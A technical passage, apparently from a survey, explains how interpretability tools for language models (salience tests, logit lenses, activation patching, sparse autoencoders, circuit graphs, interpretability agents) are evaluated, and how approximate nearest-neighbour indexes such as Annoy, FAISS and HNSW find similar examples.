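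Removal tests can be unfair. Some blank out words at random, using each word's score to set its chance of staying. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) noticed that a method with generally higher scores keeps more of the text, so it tends to do better when the test measures whether the remaining words are enough. On long film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept only 18. Random scores came second out of eight methods on that test, ahead of integrated gradients.

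Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same expected share of words. They then compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using five datasets. No method was clearly best at finding words sufficient for the prediction. Most beat random scores only when more than half the text remained.

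That is discouraging for anyone who looks only at the few most strongly highlighted words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context. Their method had the best average on both models in the opposite test, which removes the high-scoring words, but on one model it led by only 0.520 to 0.517.

Randomisation tests check a more basic requirement, that a salience map depends on what the model has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and recomputed the maps. Some methods produced much the same maps as before, so those maps could not have depended on the training. Methods that fail this test are of little use for debugging, though a method that passes may still be wrong.

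A third approach uses tasks where researchers know which words should matter. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a test from real sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They score how much each word contributes to the model's preference for one verb form over the other, then measure how much of the positive score falls on the subject. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) joins two passages, the second containing the answer to a question, and checks whether the scores concentrate on the evidence in that passage.

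These tests assume that the model uses the evidence a person would use. This assumption is fairly safe for grammar, although a word like "many" can also show that a subject is plural. It is less safe for the question test, whose second passages come from a science dataset. A large model may have learned the answer in training and barely need the passage. A map that did not highlight the passage would then be faithful but score poorly.

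Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the underlying problem is how developers train the models. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, while users usually want to know what would happen if a word were absent. Removing the word tests this directly, but it can create a text unlike anything in the training set, so the result may partly reflect how the model responds to unusual input.

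To solve this, they hide tokens at random throughout training, so that a missing word is a normal input. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, this way, and made further changes to make it interpretable. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This method doesn't help someone who has to explain a model that others have already trained in the usual way, though developers can add the masking in a later round of training.

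### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against reading attention weights as a salience map, even though the model already computes them and they indicate how strongly each token draws on the others. They trained recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. They could also shuffle the weights, or search for very different ones, and often get almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to call any one set of weights the reason for that prediction.

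Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one datapoint at a time after training, whereas a real model learns its attention together with the rest of its parameters. They instead trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. This worked to some extent, but the altered weights were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. On some datasets, equal weights for every word did about as well as learned ones, so those datasets could not settle the question. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible.

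Their reply weakens the claim that attention never explains anything, but it doesn't show that the weights reliably identify which words mattered. The case for using the weights directly is even weaker for current language models, which have many layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. In the upper layers, a token's vector already contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on it may not mean that the word itself mattered. In Huang and Chan's test of removing high-scoring words, last-layer attention did slightly worse than random scores on one model (0.768 against 0.779) and slightly better on the other (0.507 against 0.499). It beat random scores on both models when the test kept the high-scoring words.

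Attention-based rankings can also change when a model's weights change only slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares ten copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights. Their word rankings had an average correlation of 0.637, and "not" and "bad" swapped places 40% of the time. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% were unstable in this sense, compared with 14.5% when the copies differed through extra training. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

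*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that averaging attention over all heads works nearly as well as a fitted model like LIME's for some language models but poorly for others. The paper's method learns how much weight to give each head, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model.

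## Viewing a model's internal layers and features

A salience map links the input words to a prediction but doesn't show the layers in between. Other tools convert a token's representation in those layers into something a person can read, though the conversion can go wrong in different ways.

### The logit lens

A language model gets its final scores, or logits, by multiplying the last layer's representation by a fixed matrix. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula as

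logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

where hₗ is the representation at layer l, "norm" rescales it, W_U is the output matrix and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers did nothing.

In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) applied the lens to Pythia-70M, a very small model with six layers, using the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". Part of their grid is below. Each cell shows the most likely next token after the word at the top of its column.

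| Layer | is | the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the | capital | of | Tokyo |
| 5 | located | largest | centre | Tokyo |
| 4 | capital | largest | of | capital |
| 3 | now | world | wide | business |
| 2 | built | same | wide | producing |
| 1 | an | same | scape | such |

In the last column, "Tokyo" is the top token only at layers 5 and 6. The grid doesn't show how small its lead is, so most tools also shade each cell by probability. Even at layer 6, the probability of "Tokyo" is only 8.2%.

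The lower rows need more caution because the lens assumes that the middle layers store a concept in the same form as the last layer, which is often untrue. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites earlier work showing that the lens is biased towards some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. So "such" at layer 1 is poor evidence that the model was leaning towards "such". LensLapse offers both BLOOM and OPT in its menu and still shows a full grid of words for them. Okada and colleagues checked that their software computes the lens correctly, but they leave how far to trust it on different models to future work.

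A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to correct for the change of form between layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers estimate how a small change to a representation at layer l would change the last layer's representations, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix Jₗ for each layer, and then compute

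lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ))

If Jₗ leaves every vector unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. Because of the averaging, the readout shows words that the representation tends to make the model produce at some point, in many contexts, not necessarily the next word here. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, gives the example of asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and "spiders" tops the lens readout.

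The readouts are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic version covers only concepts that fit in a single token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an invited outside assessment, replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, though it's less clear how well the method works on very small models. Someone also has to fit the lens to each model in advance, but by July 2026 Neuronpedia had ready-made lenses for 36 models.

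### Moving through training with LensLapse

LensLapse runs the logit lens on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The user picks a prompt and drags a slider from the untrained model to the finished one, and cells flash when their top word changes. Clicking a cell plots the probabilities of a few tokens across all the checkpoints. Pythia-70M has 38 checkpoints, covering 143,000 training steps.

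At step 64, five common tokens, including the comma, "the" and "and", fill 67% of the cells across 16 test prompts. "Tokyo" first ranks top at step 8,000, but it loses that place at most checkpoints between steps 12,000 and 56,000, with a low of 3.0% at step 32,000. It ranks top at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints. A researcher who looked at a single checkpoint could conclude that the model had learned the fact or that it hadn't, depending on the checkpoint.

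Okada and colleagues also compared when different completions first appear. The model completes a simple line of code by step 1,000, common phrases by steps 2,000 to 3,000, "Tokyo" at step 8,000 and "Washington" at step 32,000. They see a progression from syntax to facts, but a handful of prompts is weak evidence for that, and first appearances can be unstable, as with "Tokyo".

The model runs inside the browser, so prompts never leave the user's computer and nobody has to maintain a server. Okada and colleagues timed the browser version only on models of 14 to 160 million parameters, and larger ones may need precomputed results or a server. They also found that storing each weight in 8 bits, a common way of shrinking models for browsers, badly distorts the display. On the final checkpoint, it changed the top word in 48% of last-layer cells. A more careful 8-bit variant changed 29%, and storing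 the weights in 16 bits changed none.

### Activation patching and PatchLens

The lens shows what a representation seems to contain, but the model may not use it. Activation patching tests this by copying a representation from one run into another. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the tool saves its representations.
2. The model processes a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and predicts "Rome".
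3. The model processes the target prompt again, but the tool replaces one representation with the saved one from the source run.

The effect is the change in the output between the second and third runs, for example the rise in the probability of "Paris".

PatchLens, by Lincroft and colleagues, lets the user copy an activation from one prompt to another with the mouse. Both prompts appear as logit-lens grids, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Clicking the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct shows its ten most likely tokens, with "France" first and "Paris" third. The user drags that cell onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", at the same layer. A third grid appears, and its final prediction is "Paris". Coloured cells mark what changed. Changes can appear only at higher layers, and only at "um" or later tokens, because a token cannot affect the tokens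 before it.

Patching gives better evidence than a lens readout, because the user has altered something inside the model and seen the prediction change. But the patch replaces the whole vector, which may hold a lot of information about the Eiffel Tower that the lens doesn't display. Lincroft and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they suggest that the result shows the output depended on the tokens the user read in the cell. They do warn that one patch doesn't show that the information is stored only there, or that the same place matters for other prompts. Researchers normally repeat the experiment across layers, tokens and many pairs of prompts, but PatchLens patches one cell at a time for simplicity.

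A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the relevant information may be somewhere else or the two prompts may be a poor match. The method works best when the prompts differ in only one respect and each has a predictable one-token answer. Even a stray space at the end of a prompt can change the prediction.

PatchLens avoids the browser's limit on model size by running models on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research facility. Users can choose models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B, whose 126 layers don't fit on a screen, so they can collapse some of them. PatchLens uses the plain logit lens rather than a fitted one because it works on any hosted model without preparation, but the words shown on the cells that users drag are less reliable in the early layers.

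### Features and their pages

A lens translates a whole representation into tokens. A sparse autoencoder instead splits it into features, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable pattern, such as French slang or the names of cities. It is a small network that someone trains separately on representations saved from the model. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

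where h is the representation, f lists how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the features. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, so the network has to rebuild the representation accurately while keeping the total activation low.

A toy example shows why this favours a few active features. Suppose the representation is (1.2, 1.6) and the available features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The network could rebuild the representation exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, for a total activation of 2.8. It could also rebuild it exactly from 2 of the third feature alone, for a total of 2, so training pushes the network toward the second option. Real autoencoders usually have many more features than the representation has numbers, but only a few are active on any one token.

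Training gives each feature a direction but doesn't label what it represents. To find out what a feature responds to, the builders of a feature browser run the model over a large collection of texts, record the feature's activation on every token and display the texts with the highest activations. Neuronpedia's pages also list the output tokens the feature promotes and how often it is active, and let users test the feature on their own text.

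The highest activations alone can mislead, though they are a quick way to form a guess. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, described an earlier browser for individual neurons that showed each neuron's 20 strongest examples, each 1,024 tokens long. For some of its models, the examples came from 2 billion tokens of text, so a page covered about one token in 100,000. Garde and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's behaviour on these examples may not be typical. A feature whose top texts are all about cameras could also respond, more weakly, to telescopes or to something unrelated. The sign of an activation also matters in an unusual model that OpenAI trained on Python code. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, show a neuron with its strongest positive activations on the keyword "for" and its strongest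 negative ones, which an ordinary page would omit, on the function "sorted".

A language model writes most feature labels after reading the feature's top examples, the text that activates it most strongly, so the labels depend on what the model was shown. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that the standard method labelled "citation numbers". A new method also used the token after each top example, which was always "8", and produced the label "say 8". On Neuronpedia's page for a feature of Llama 3.1 8B, one model's label is "lens", while another model's label describes technical camera terms, including "aperture". The user would have to test the feature on new sentences to find out which label is more accurate.

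The features are also partly a product of the autoencoder. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists known problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, single concepts split across several features, and features that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start.

In autumn 2026, Neuronpedia held over five terabytes of data, and users could search more than 50 million features and other vectors for models including Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Users can also "steer" a model by strengthening or weakening a feature and comparing the replies. A browser added in June covers more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

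### How a circuit graph links features

While a feature page describes one feature across many texts, a circuit graph, also called an attribution graph, shows how many features work together on one prompt. In Neuronpedia's best-known example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, and the graph shows "Texas" features between the input and the answer.

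To build such a graph, researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict the output of part of a layer from its input, instead of reproducing the input. As *WASD* (2026) explains, replacing those parts of the model with transcoders gives a "replacement model" that approximates the original. The software runs the prompt and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Features become nodes, and contributions become weighted links. The software then removes the weak nodes and links, because the full graph would be unreadable.

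Finally, the user sorts related features into groups, or supernodes, such as "Texas". The graph is still a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may have reached the same answer in a different way. Since August 2025, Neuronpedia has let users test the hypothesis by suppressing the "Texas" group and checking whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

Anthropic released its tracing software in May 2025. Its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Users had made almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by mid-June, according to Lin. At first they could trace only Gemma-2-2B. A Neuronpedia update in January 2026 added Gemma 3 and, with some preparation, other models in Transformers, the standard open-source library.

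The early graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, so they could not show why the model attended to one token rather than another. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that add nodes for attention and list the pairs of features that made one token attend to another.

Other groups have built their own interfaces. *CLT-Forge* (2026) trains transcoders and lets users group features and intervene on a whole group at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026) has an editor for switching nodes on and off, and produces a web page with a slider that hides weaker parts of the graph. Hiding these parts makes a crowded graph readable, but it can also make almost any circuit look simple.

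### Written explanations in ELIA

ELIA, by Eidt and Feldhus, is for people who would struggle to read these graphs. The user enters a prompt for OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and chooses one of three pages. The first shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced the output. The second compares the prompt's final representation with averages from example prompts to place it on a three-dimensional plot of task types, such as translating into German or naming capitals. The third shows a circuit graph, where the user can open individual features and small sections of the network. On each page, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes an explanation based on the image and a summary of the data.

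These explanations might be wrong, so ELIA checks them. Qwen splits its explanations into separate claims, a program compares the numerical ones with the data, and Qwen evaluates the vaguer ones. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of plot.

The published examples suggest that passing the check is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. One explanation was that the token "of" helped connect "capital" to "France", "ensuring" that the model answered "Paris". The checker approved this because the average influence score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. The score supports the claim that "of" had some influence, but not that it connected the two words or ensured the answer. Another explanation was that the early layers break the text into its basic elements. Qwen accepted this as "a well-established general principle", which is no evidence about what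 this model did on this prompt.

The circuit that the text describes is also coarse. ELIA's transcoder was trained on only 24,000 text samples and has 512 features per layer for representations of 4,096 numbers. The transcoders used for Neuronpedia's first Gemma graphs have about 16,000 features per layer. In ELIA's graph for "The capital of France is", several features have nearly identical labels, such as "country-related terms" and "country-related phrases". Still, Eidt and Feldhus found that removing the features and paths ELIA identified changed the output far more than removing random ones, so the circuit captures something the model uses, even if the labels and the accompanying explanation are unreliable.

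### Agents that run the tools

Labelling and grouping features by hand is slow, so researchers are handing more of the work to AI agents. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that takes requests like "find features selective for Spanish text". One agent looks for features that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others, partly by grouping prompts with similar activations. A second agent proposes a description of a feature, then writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not. The agent runs all the prompts through the model and revises the description if the feature doesn't respond as predicted.

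One feature's original label described knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, descriptions involving code and medical research scored about equally well, so the system reported that no single label fitted.

The overall results are less convincing than these cases. A revised description beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could revise each description up to four times, and a win for any revision counted. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also revised the descriptions using the same measures that the researchers used to rank them.

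Agents are also taking over the work of interpreting circuit graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes software that automatically traces a circuit, groups its features and writes a description of each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to form the groups. On 100 prompts about capitals that needed two steps, like the Dallas example, the model found the intermediate step in 97. They then had it annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia prompts, and a language model picked out the ones worth human review. The capitals prompts have a known intermediate step, but most of the Wikipedia prompts presumably don't, so a mistaken grouping there would be harder to notice.

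Natural language autoencoders skip the features. One model turns a representation into a paragraph of English, and another tries to rebuild the representation from that paragraph, which gives a score for training. Neuronpedia has offered these autoencoders since May 2026. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that they can confabulate, or sometimes produce incorrect explanations. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because a paragraph can contain false statements and still carry enough information to rebuild the representation. Lin and Chanin were still asking for a reliable benchmark that would be hard to game.

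In August 2026 Neuronpedia released the software that runs its lenses, circuit tracing and steering. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) expects people to use it through their own AI agents. An agent can run many more experiments than a person clicking through a website, including checks of a feature on new text, which readers of a feature page have to do themselves.

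## How an index finds similar examples quickly

While investigating an error in a generated news summary, Tenney and colleagues used LIT to retrieve the 25 most similar training examples with one click. For this to work, someone must first compute and store a vector for each training example. Given n stored vectors of d numbers each, the tool must return the k closest to the vector for the example on screen.

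The simplest program compares the query with all n vectors. An approximate nearest-neighbour index organises the vectors in advance so that each search can skip most of them, but the search may miss some of the true nearest neighbours. Recall is the share of true nearest neighbours that the search finds, so a search that returns 23 of 25 has a recall of 0.92.

### Three measures of closeness

For a query q and a stored vector x, the usual measures are

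Euclidean distance = √Σ(qᵢ − xᵢ)²

inner product = q · x = Σ qᵢxᵢ

cosine = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A small distance means that two vectors are close, as does a large inner product or cosine. The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors. The three measures can disagree completely, as they do here for the query (2, 0):

| Stored vector | Euclidean distance | Cosine | Inner product |
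|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 4 |
| (4, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 8 |
| (5, 5) | 5.83 | 0.71 | 10 |

Euclidean distance picks (2, 1) as the nearest neighbour, cosine picks (4, 0) and the inner product picks (5, 5).

The disagreement comes from the lengths of the stored vectors. Expanding the square of the distance gives

‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2(q · x)

The query's length is the same in every comparison. If the stored vectors also have equal lengths, only the inner product varies, so all three measures give the same ranking. Many tools therefore scale every vector to length 1. The documentation for Spotify's *Annoy*, a widely used search library, gives the Euclidean distance between two such vectors as √(2 − 2 cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. After scaling, all three measures would pick (4, 0).

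Scaling removes differences in vector length, which sometimes helps. Zhang and Miller (2025) point out in *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* that frequent words tend to have longer vectors in word embeddings. The inner product favours long vectors, so it may return common words where the cosine would return closer matches in meaning.

With the inner product, a vector also need not be its own nearest neighbour. The vector (2, 1) has an inner product of 5 with itself and 15 with (5, 5). This is awkward for an index that groups nearby vectors. Annoy avoids the problem with a method published by Yoram Bachrach and colleagues in 2014. The method adds one number to each stored vector to make all the lengths equal. The three vectors in the table become (2, 1, √45), (4, 0, √34) and (5, 5, 0), each of length √50. The query becomes (2, 0, 0), so its inner products don't change,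 and ranking by cosine now gives the same order as ranking by inner product.

Captum, a library of explanation methods for neural networks, uses Annoy in this way. Some of its methods score each training example by its inner product with the example being explained, so the highest-scoring examples are the nearest neighbours by that measure.

### The cost of an exact search

Each inner product takes d multiplications, so an exact search takes n × d. The news dataset in Tenney and colleagues' case study has about 287,000 training articles. If each vector had 768 numbers, an exact search would need about 220 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in well under a second. The datasets LIT can display are smaller still, so a user could search them exactly for neighbours and not worry about recall.

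An index becomes useful when a tool stores a vector for every token or covers a much larger training set. SNLI has roughly 550,000 training pairs of about 20 tokens each, which would produce 11 million token vectors. At 768 numbers per vector, they would take up 34 gigabytes, more than most laptops can hold in memory. Without an index, searching 11 billion vectors of 1,024 numbers each would take 11 trillion multiplications per query. The program would also have to read 45 terabytes of data, which takes seven and a half minutes at 100 gigabytes per second.

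In two or three dimensions, a k-d tree makes exact search fast. The program splits the points at the median of the first coordinate, splits each half at the median of the second, and continues until each cell contains only a few points. To answer a query, it finds the query's cell and the nearest point inside, then checks any other cell that could contain a closer point.

Suppose a million points follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of three dimensions. For a query near the centre, the nearest neighbour is about 0.02 away. Few cell boundaries are that close to the query, so the program can ignore almost all the other cells.

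With 300 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical query is about 20 away and the average point is between 24 and 25 away. The boundaries are still mostly within 1 or 2 of the query, so the program has to visit nearly every cell. A million points also allow only about 20 splits in a row, so the path to any cell depends on at most 20 of the 300 coordinates. Real embeddings are less extreme than this random data because their coordinates are correlated, but k-d trees usually still fail on them.

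Other exact methods have similar problems. For n points in d dimensions, they have either a query time proportional to d × n or storage that grows as n to a power proportional to d, according to Indyk's (2007) lecture slides *Approximate Proximity Problems in High Dimensions via Locality-Sensitive Hashing*.

Theorists therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. If some stored point lies within distance r of the query, the index must return a point within c × r, where c is a little more than 1. In lecture notes from Dartmouth, a randomised index has to achieve this only with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

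This guarantee can be very weak in high dimensions. In the 300-dimensional example, c = 1.25 allows the index to return any point within a distance of 25, which includes a point at the average distance. For a tool that shows people similar examples, recall is usually more informative.

### Hashing

For its neighbour lookup, LIT's paper cites *Near-Optimal Hashing Algorithms for Approximate Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensions* (Andoni and Indyk, 2006) on locality-sensitive hashing. A locality-sensitive hash function tends to put similar items in the same bucket, whereas an ordinary hash function usually scatters them. *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) defines a locality-sensitive function as one that gives two items the same hash value with a probability equal to their similarity.

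The version that is easiest to follow uses random hyperplanes, which are flat boundaries through the origin:

1. The program draws ten random vectors. For each stored vector, it computes the inner product with each of the ten and writes 1 if the result is zero or more and 0 if it is negative.
2. The ten bits, for example 1011001110, are the address of a bucket, and the program puts the stored vector there.
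3. It repeats this with new random vectors until it has ten separate tables of buckets.
4. For a query, it computes the ten addresses, collects every vector in those ten buckets, computes their exact distances and returns the k closest.

Each bit records which side of one boundary a vector is on. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees get different bits only if the boundary passes between them, which has a probability of θ/180. At 18 degrees, they share a bit with probability 0.9 and all ten bits with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The probability of missing each other in all ten tables is (1 − 0.35)¹⁰, or about 1.4%, so the search finds the pair about 98.6% of the time. The same calculation for other angles gives:

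| Angle | Share one bit | Share all ten bits | Meet in at least one of ten tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18° | 0.90 | 0.35 | 98.6% |
| 30° | 0.83 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 45° | 0.75 | 0.056 | 44% |
| 60° | 0.67 | 0.017 | 16% |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.001 | 1% |

If most of a million stored vectors are at about 90 degrees to the query, the program computes about 10,000 distances instead of a million. But if the query's nearest neighbours are at 45 degrees, the program misses more than half of them. Forty tables would find 90% of the neighbours at 45 degrees, but would need four times the memory and roughly four times as many distance computations.

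The method works badly if unrelated texts are also close together. Zhang and Miller cite findings that sentence embeddings from models like BERT tend to cluster along a few dominant directions. If unrelated texts are typically 45 degrees apart, the ten tables return 44% of the collection. Subtracting the average vector from every embedding before hashing often helps, because it spreads the directions out.

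Andoni and Indyk's own algorithm is more elaborate and works with Euclidean distance. Leaving out smaller terms, its query time grows as d × n^(1/c²), which is nearly the best possible for a method of this kind. For a million vectors, the factor n^(1/c²) is about 32 when c is 2 and about 91,000 when c is 1.1, so queries take much longer as the guarantee approaches exact search.

The theory has also led to better practical methods. *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* describes hash functions that have the best possible growth rate for angles and beat random hyperplanes in practice. It includes a "multiprobe" version. Multiprobe searches also look in buckets that the query narrowly missed, so they need fewer tables.

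### Random-projection trees

LIT's paper cites hashing, but its software appears to use trees. Google's *pyproject.toml*, which lists the packages LIT 1.1.1 requires, includes only one library made specifically for neighbour search, the tree-based Annoy. Erik Bernhardsson wrote Annoy ("Approximate Nearest Neighbors Oh Yeah") at Spotify, which uses it to recommend music.

To build a tree, Annoy picks two stored vectors at random and splits the set with a boundary halfway between them. It then splits each side the same way, and repeats until every group is small. The boundaries can run in any direction, whereas a k-d tree cuts along one coordinate at a time. Unlike random hyperplanes through the origin, they also follow the data, because Annoy is more likely to pick vectors from crowded regions and so divides those regions more finely.

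A single tree often separates close neighbours, since a query near a boundary may have its nearest neighbour on the other side. Annoy therefore builds many trees with different random splits. A search goes down all of them, pools the vectors it finds and computes their exact distances to the query. If each tree had an independent 30% chance of putting a particular neighbour in the query's group, the chance of finding that neighbour in at least one of ten trees would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The search can also explore the other side of a boundary near the query.

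A user can adjust two settings, the number of trees and search_k. The number of trees is chosen when building the index, and more trees improve accuracy but use more memory. Search_k limits how many nodes a search inspects, so raising it improves accuracy but slows each search. By default, Annoy sets search_k to the number of trees multiplied by the number of neighbours requested. Captum builds ten trees by default, so a search for 25 neighbours inspects up to 250 nodes. That is very few for a collection of millions, and Spotify recommends making both settings as large as memory and time allow.

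Spotify says Annoy works better below about 100 dimensions, but still "surprisingly well" up to 1,000. BERT's standard embeddings have 768, so they fall in the range where Annoy works less well. The finished index is a file that several programs can share without each loading its own copy. This suits an interpretability tool, which usually searches a fixed training set. But users can't add vectors to a finished index, so they have to build a new one if the training set grows or a change to the model alters its embeddings.

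### Inverted files and compressed vectors

An inverted file groups the vectors into clusters so that a search covers only the clusters closest to the query. To build one for a million vectors, a program might find 1,000 cluster centres with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors. The program then stores a list of the vectors in each cluster.

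The program computes the distance from the query to each of the 1,000 cluster centres, then searches the ten closest clusters. If the clusters are equal in size, these ten hold 10,000 vectors, so the search computes 11,000 distances instead of a million. It misses any neighbour that lies just across a boundary in a cluster it didn't search. Searching 50 clusters would find more of these neighbours but would require 51,000 distance computations. Real clusters are uneven, so some queries take much longer than others.

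This saves time but not memory. Product quantization deals with memory by storing a short code in place of each vector:

1. The program cuts each vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 blocks of 16.
2. For each block position, it runs k-means on a sample of vectors to find 256 typical blocks, which form a codebook.
3. It replaces each block of each stored vector with the number of the closest typical block. There are 256 possibilities, so the number fits in one byte.

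The whole vector now takes 64 bytes instead of 4,096. For a query, the program first computes the squared distance from each of the query's 64 blocks to the 256 typical blocks in that position. It can then estimate the distance to any stored vector by looking up 64 of these values, adding them and taking the square root, without rebuilding the vector.

A small example shows the error this introduces. Suppose vectors of four numbers are cut into two blocks, and the codebook contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1). The stored vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7) becomes (1, 0) followed by (0, 1). For the query (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.25 in each block, so the estimated distance is √0.5, or 0.71. The true distance is √0.15, or 0.39. With 256 entries per codebook, the estimates are much closer, but they can still put two neighbours in the wrong order if their distances from the query are similar.

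To correct this, a program can retrieve a few hundred candidates using the codes, then load their original vectors from disk and rank them exactly. It can also encode each vector's difference from its cluster centre instead of the vector itself. The differences are smaller and vary less, so the same number of bytes describes them more precisely.

FAISS, which Meta released in 2017, is the best-known library for this. It offers exact search, hashing, inverted files, product quantization and graph indexes, and lets users combine them. Meta has used it to index 1.5 trillion vectors of 144 numbers each. Annoy is simpler to set up because it has one kind of index and two main settings, but it keeps every vector uncompressed.

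### Layered graphs

Hierarchical Navigable Small World (HNSW) is an index that links each vector to some of its neighbours and searches by following the links. Zhang and Miller describe it as the most widely adopted graph index. FAISS includes it, as do many search engines and databases.

The graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each layer above contains only a small random share of those below. Links in the sparse upper layers therefore cover long distances. A search works as follows:

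1. It starts at a fixed vector in the top layer, compares the query with that vector's neighbours and moves to the closest.
2. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, it moves down a layer and continues from the same vector.
3. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best vectors found so far, up to a maximum length called ef. It repeatedly takes the closest vector whose links it has not yet followed and adds that vector's neighbours to the list if they are close enough.
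4. It stops when the closest remaining candidate is farther from the query than the worst vector on a full list, then returns the best k.

The list in step 3 keeps the search from getting stuck. If the search kept only the best vector, it would stop at the first one with no neighbour closer to the query, even if the true nearest neighbour was a few links away. A longer list lets the search pass through less promising vectors to reach better ones, so a larger ef increases recall but requires computing more distances.

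The program can add new vectors at any time. It gives each one a random top layer, searches the graph for its nearest neighbours and links it to some of them. The links take up memory in addition to the vectors.

For the collection of 11 billion vectors with 1,024 numbers each, this matters a great deal:

| What the index stores | Bytes per vector | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors as 32-bit numbers | 4,096 | 45 terabytes |
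| Vectors as 16-bit numbers | 2,048 | 23 terabytes |
| Vectors as 8-bit numbers | 1,024 | 11 terabytes |
| Product-quantization codes (64 bytes, for illustration) | 64 | 0.7 terabytes |
| 32 graph links, in addition to any of the above | 256 | 2.8 terabytes |

Each link needs 8 bytes because 4 bytes are too few to number 11 billion vectors. The links add little to the memory used by uncompressed vectors, but they would take four times as much memory as 64-byte codes, so an inverted file is usually a better fit for a collection this size. With a million clusters, each would hold 11,000 vectors on average, and searching 100 of them would take 1.1 million quick code comparisons. Builders often use a small HNSW graph to find the 100 closest clusters, which is itself a neighbour search.

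### How much the indexes miss

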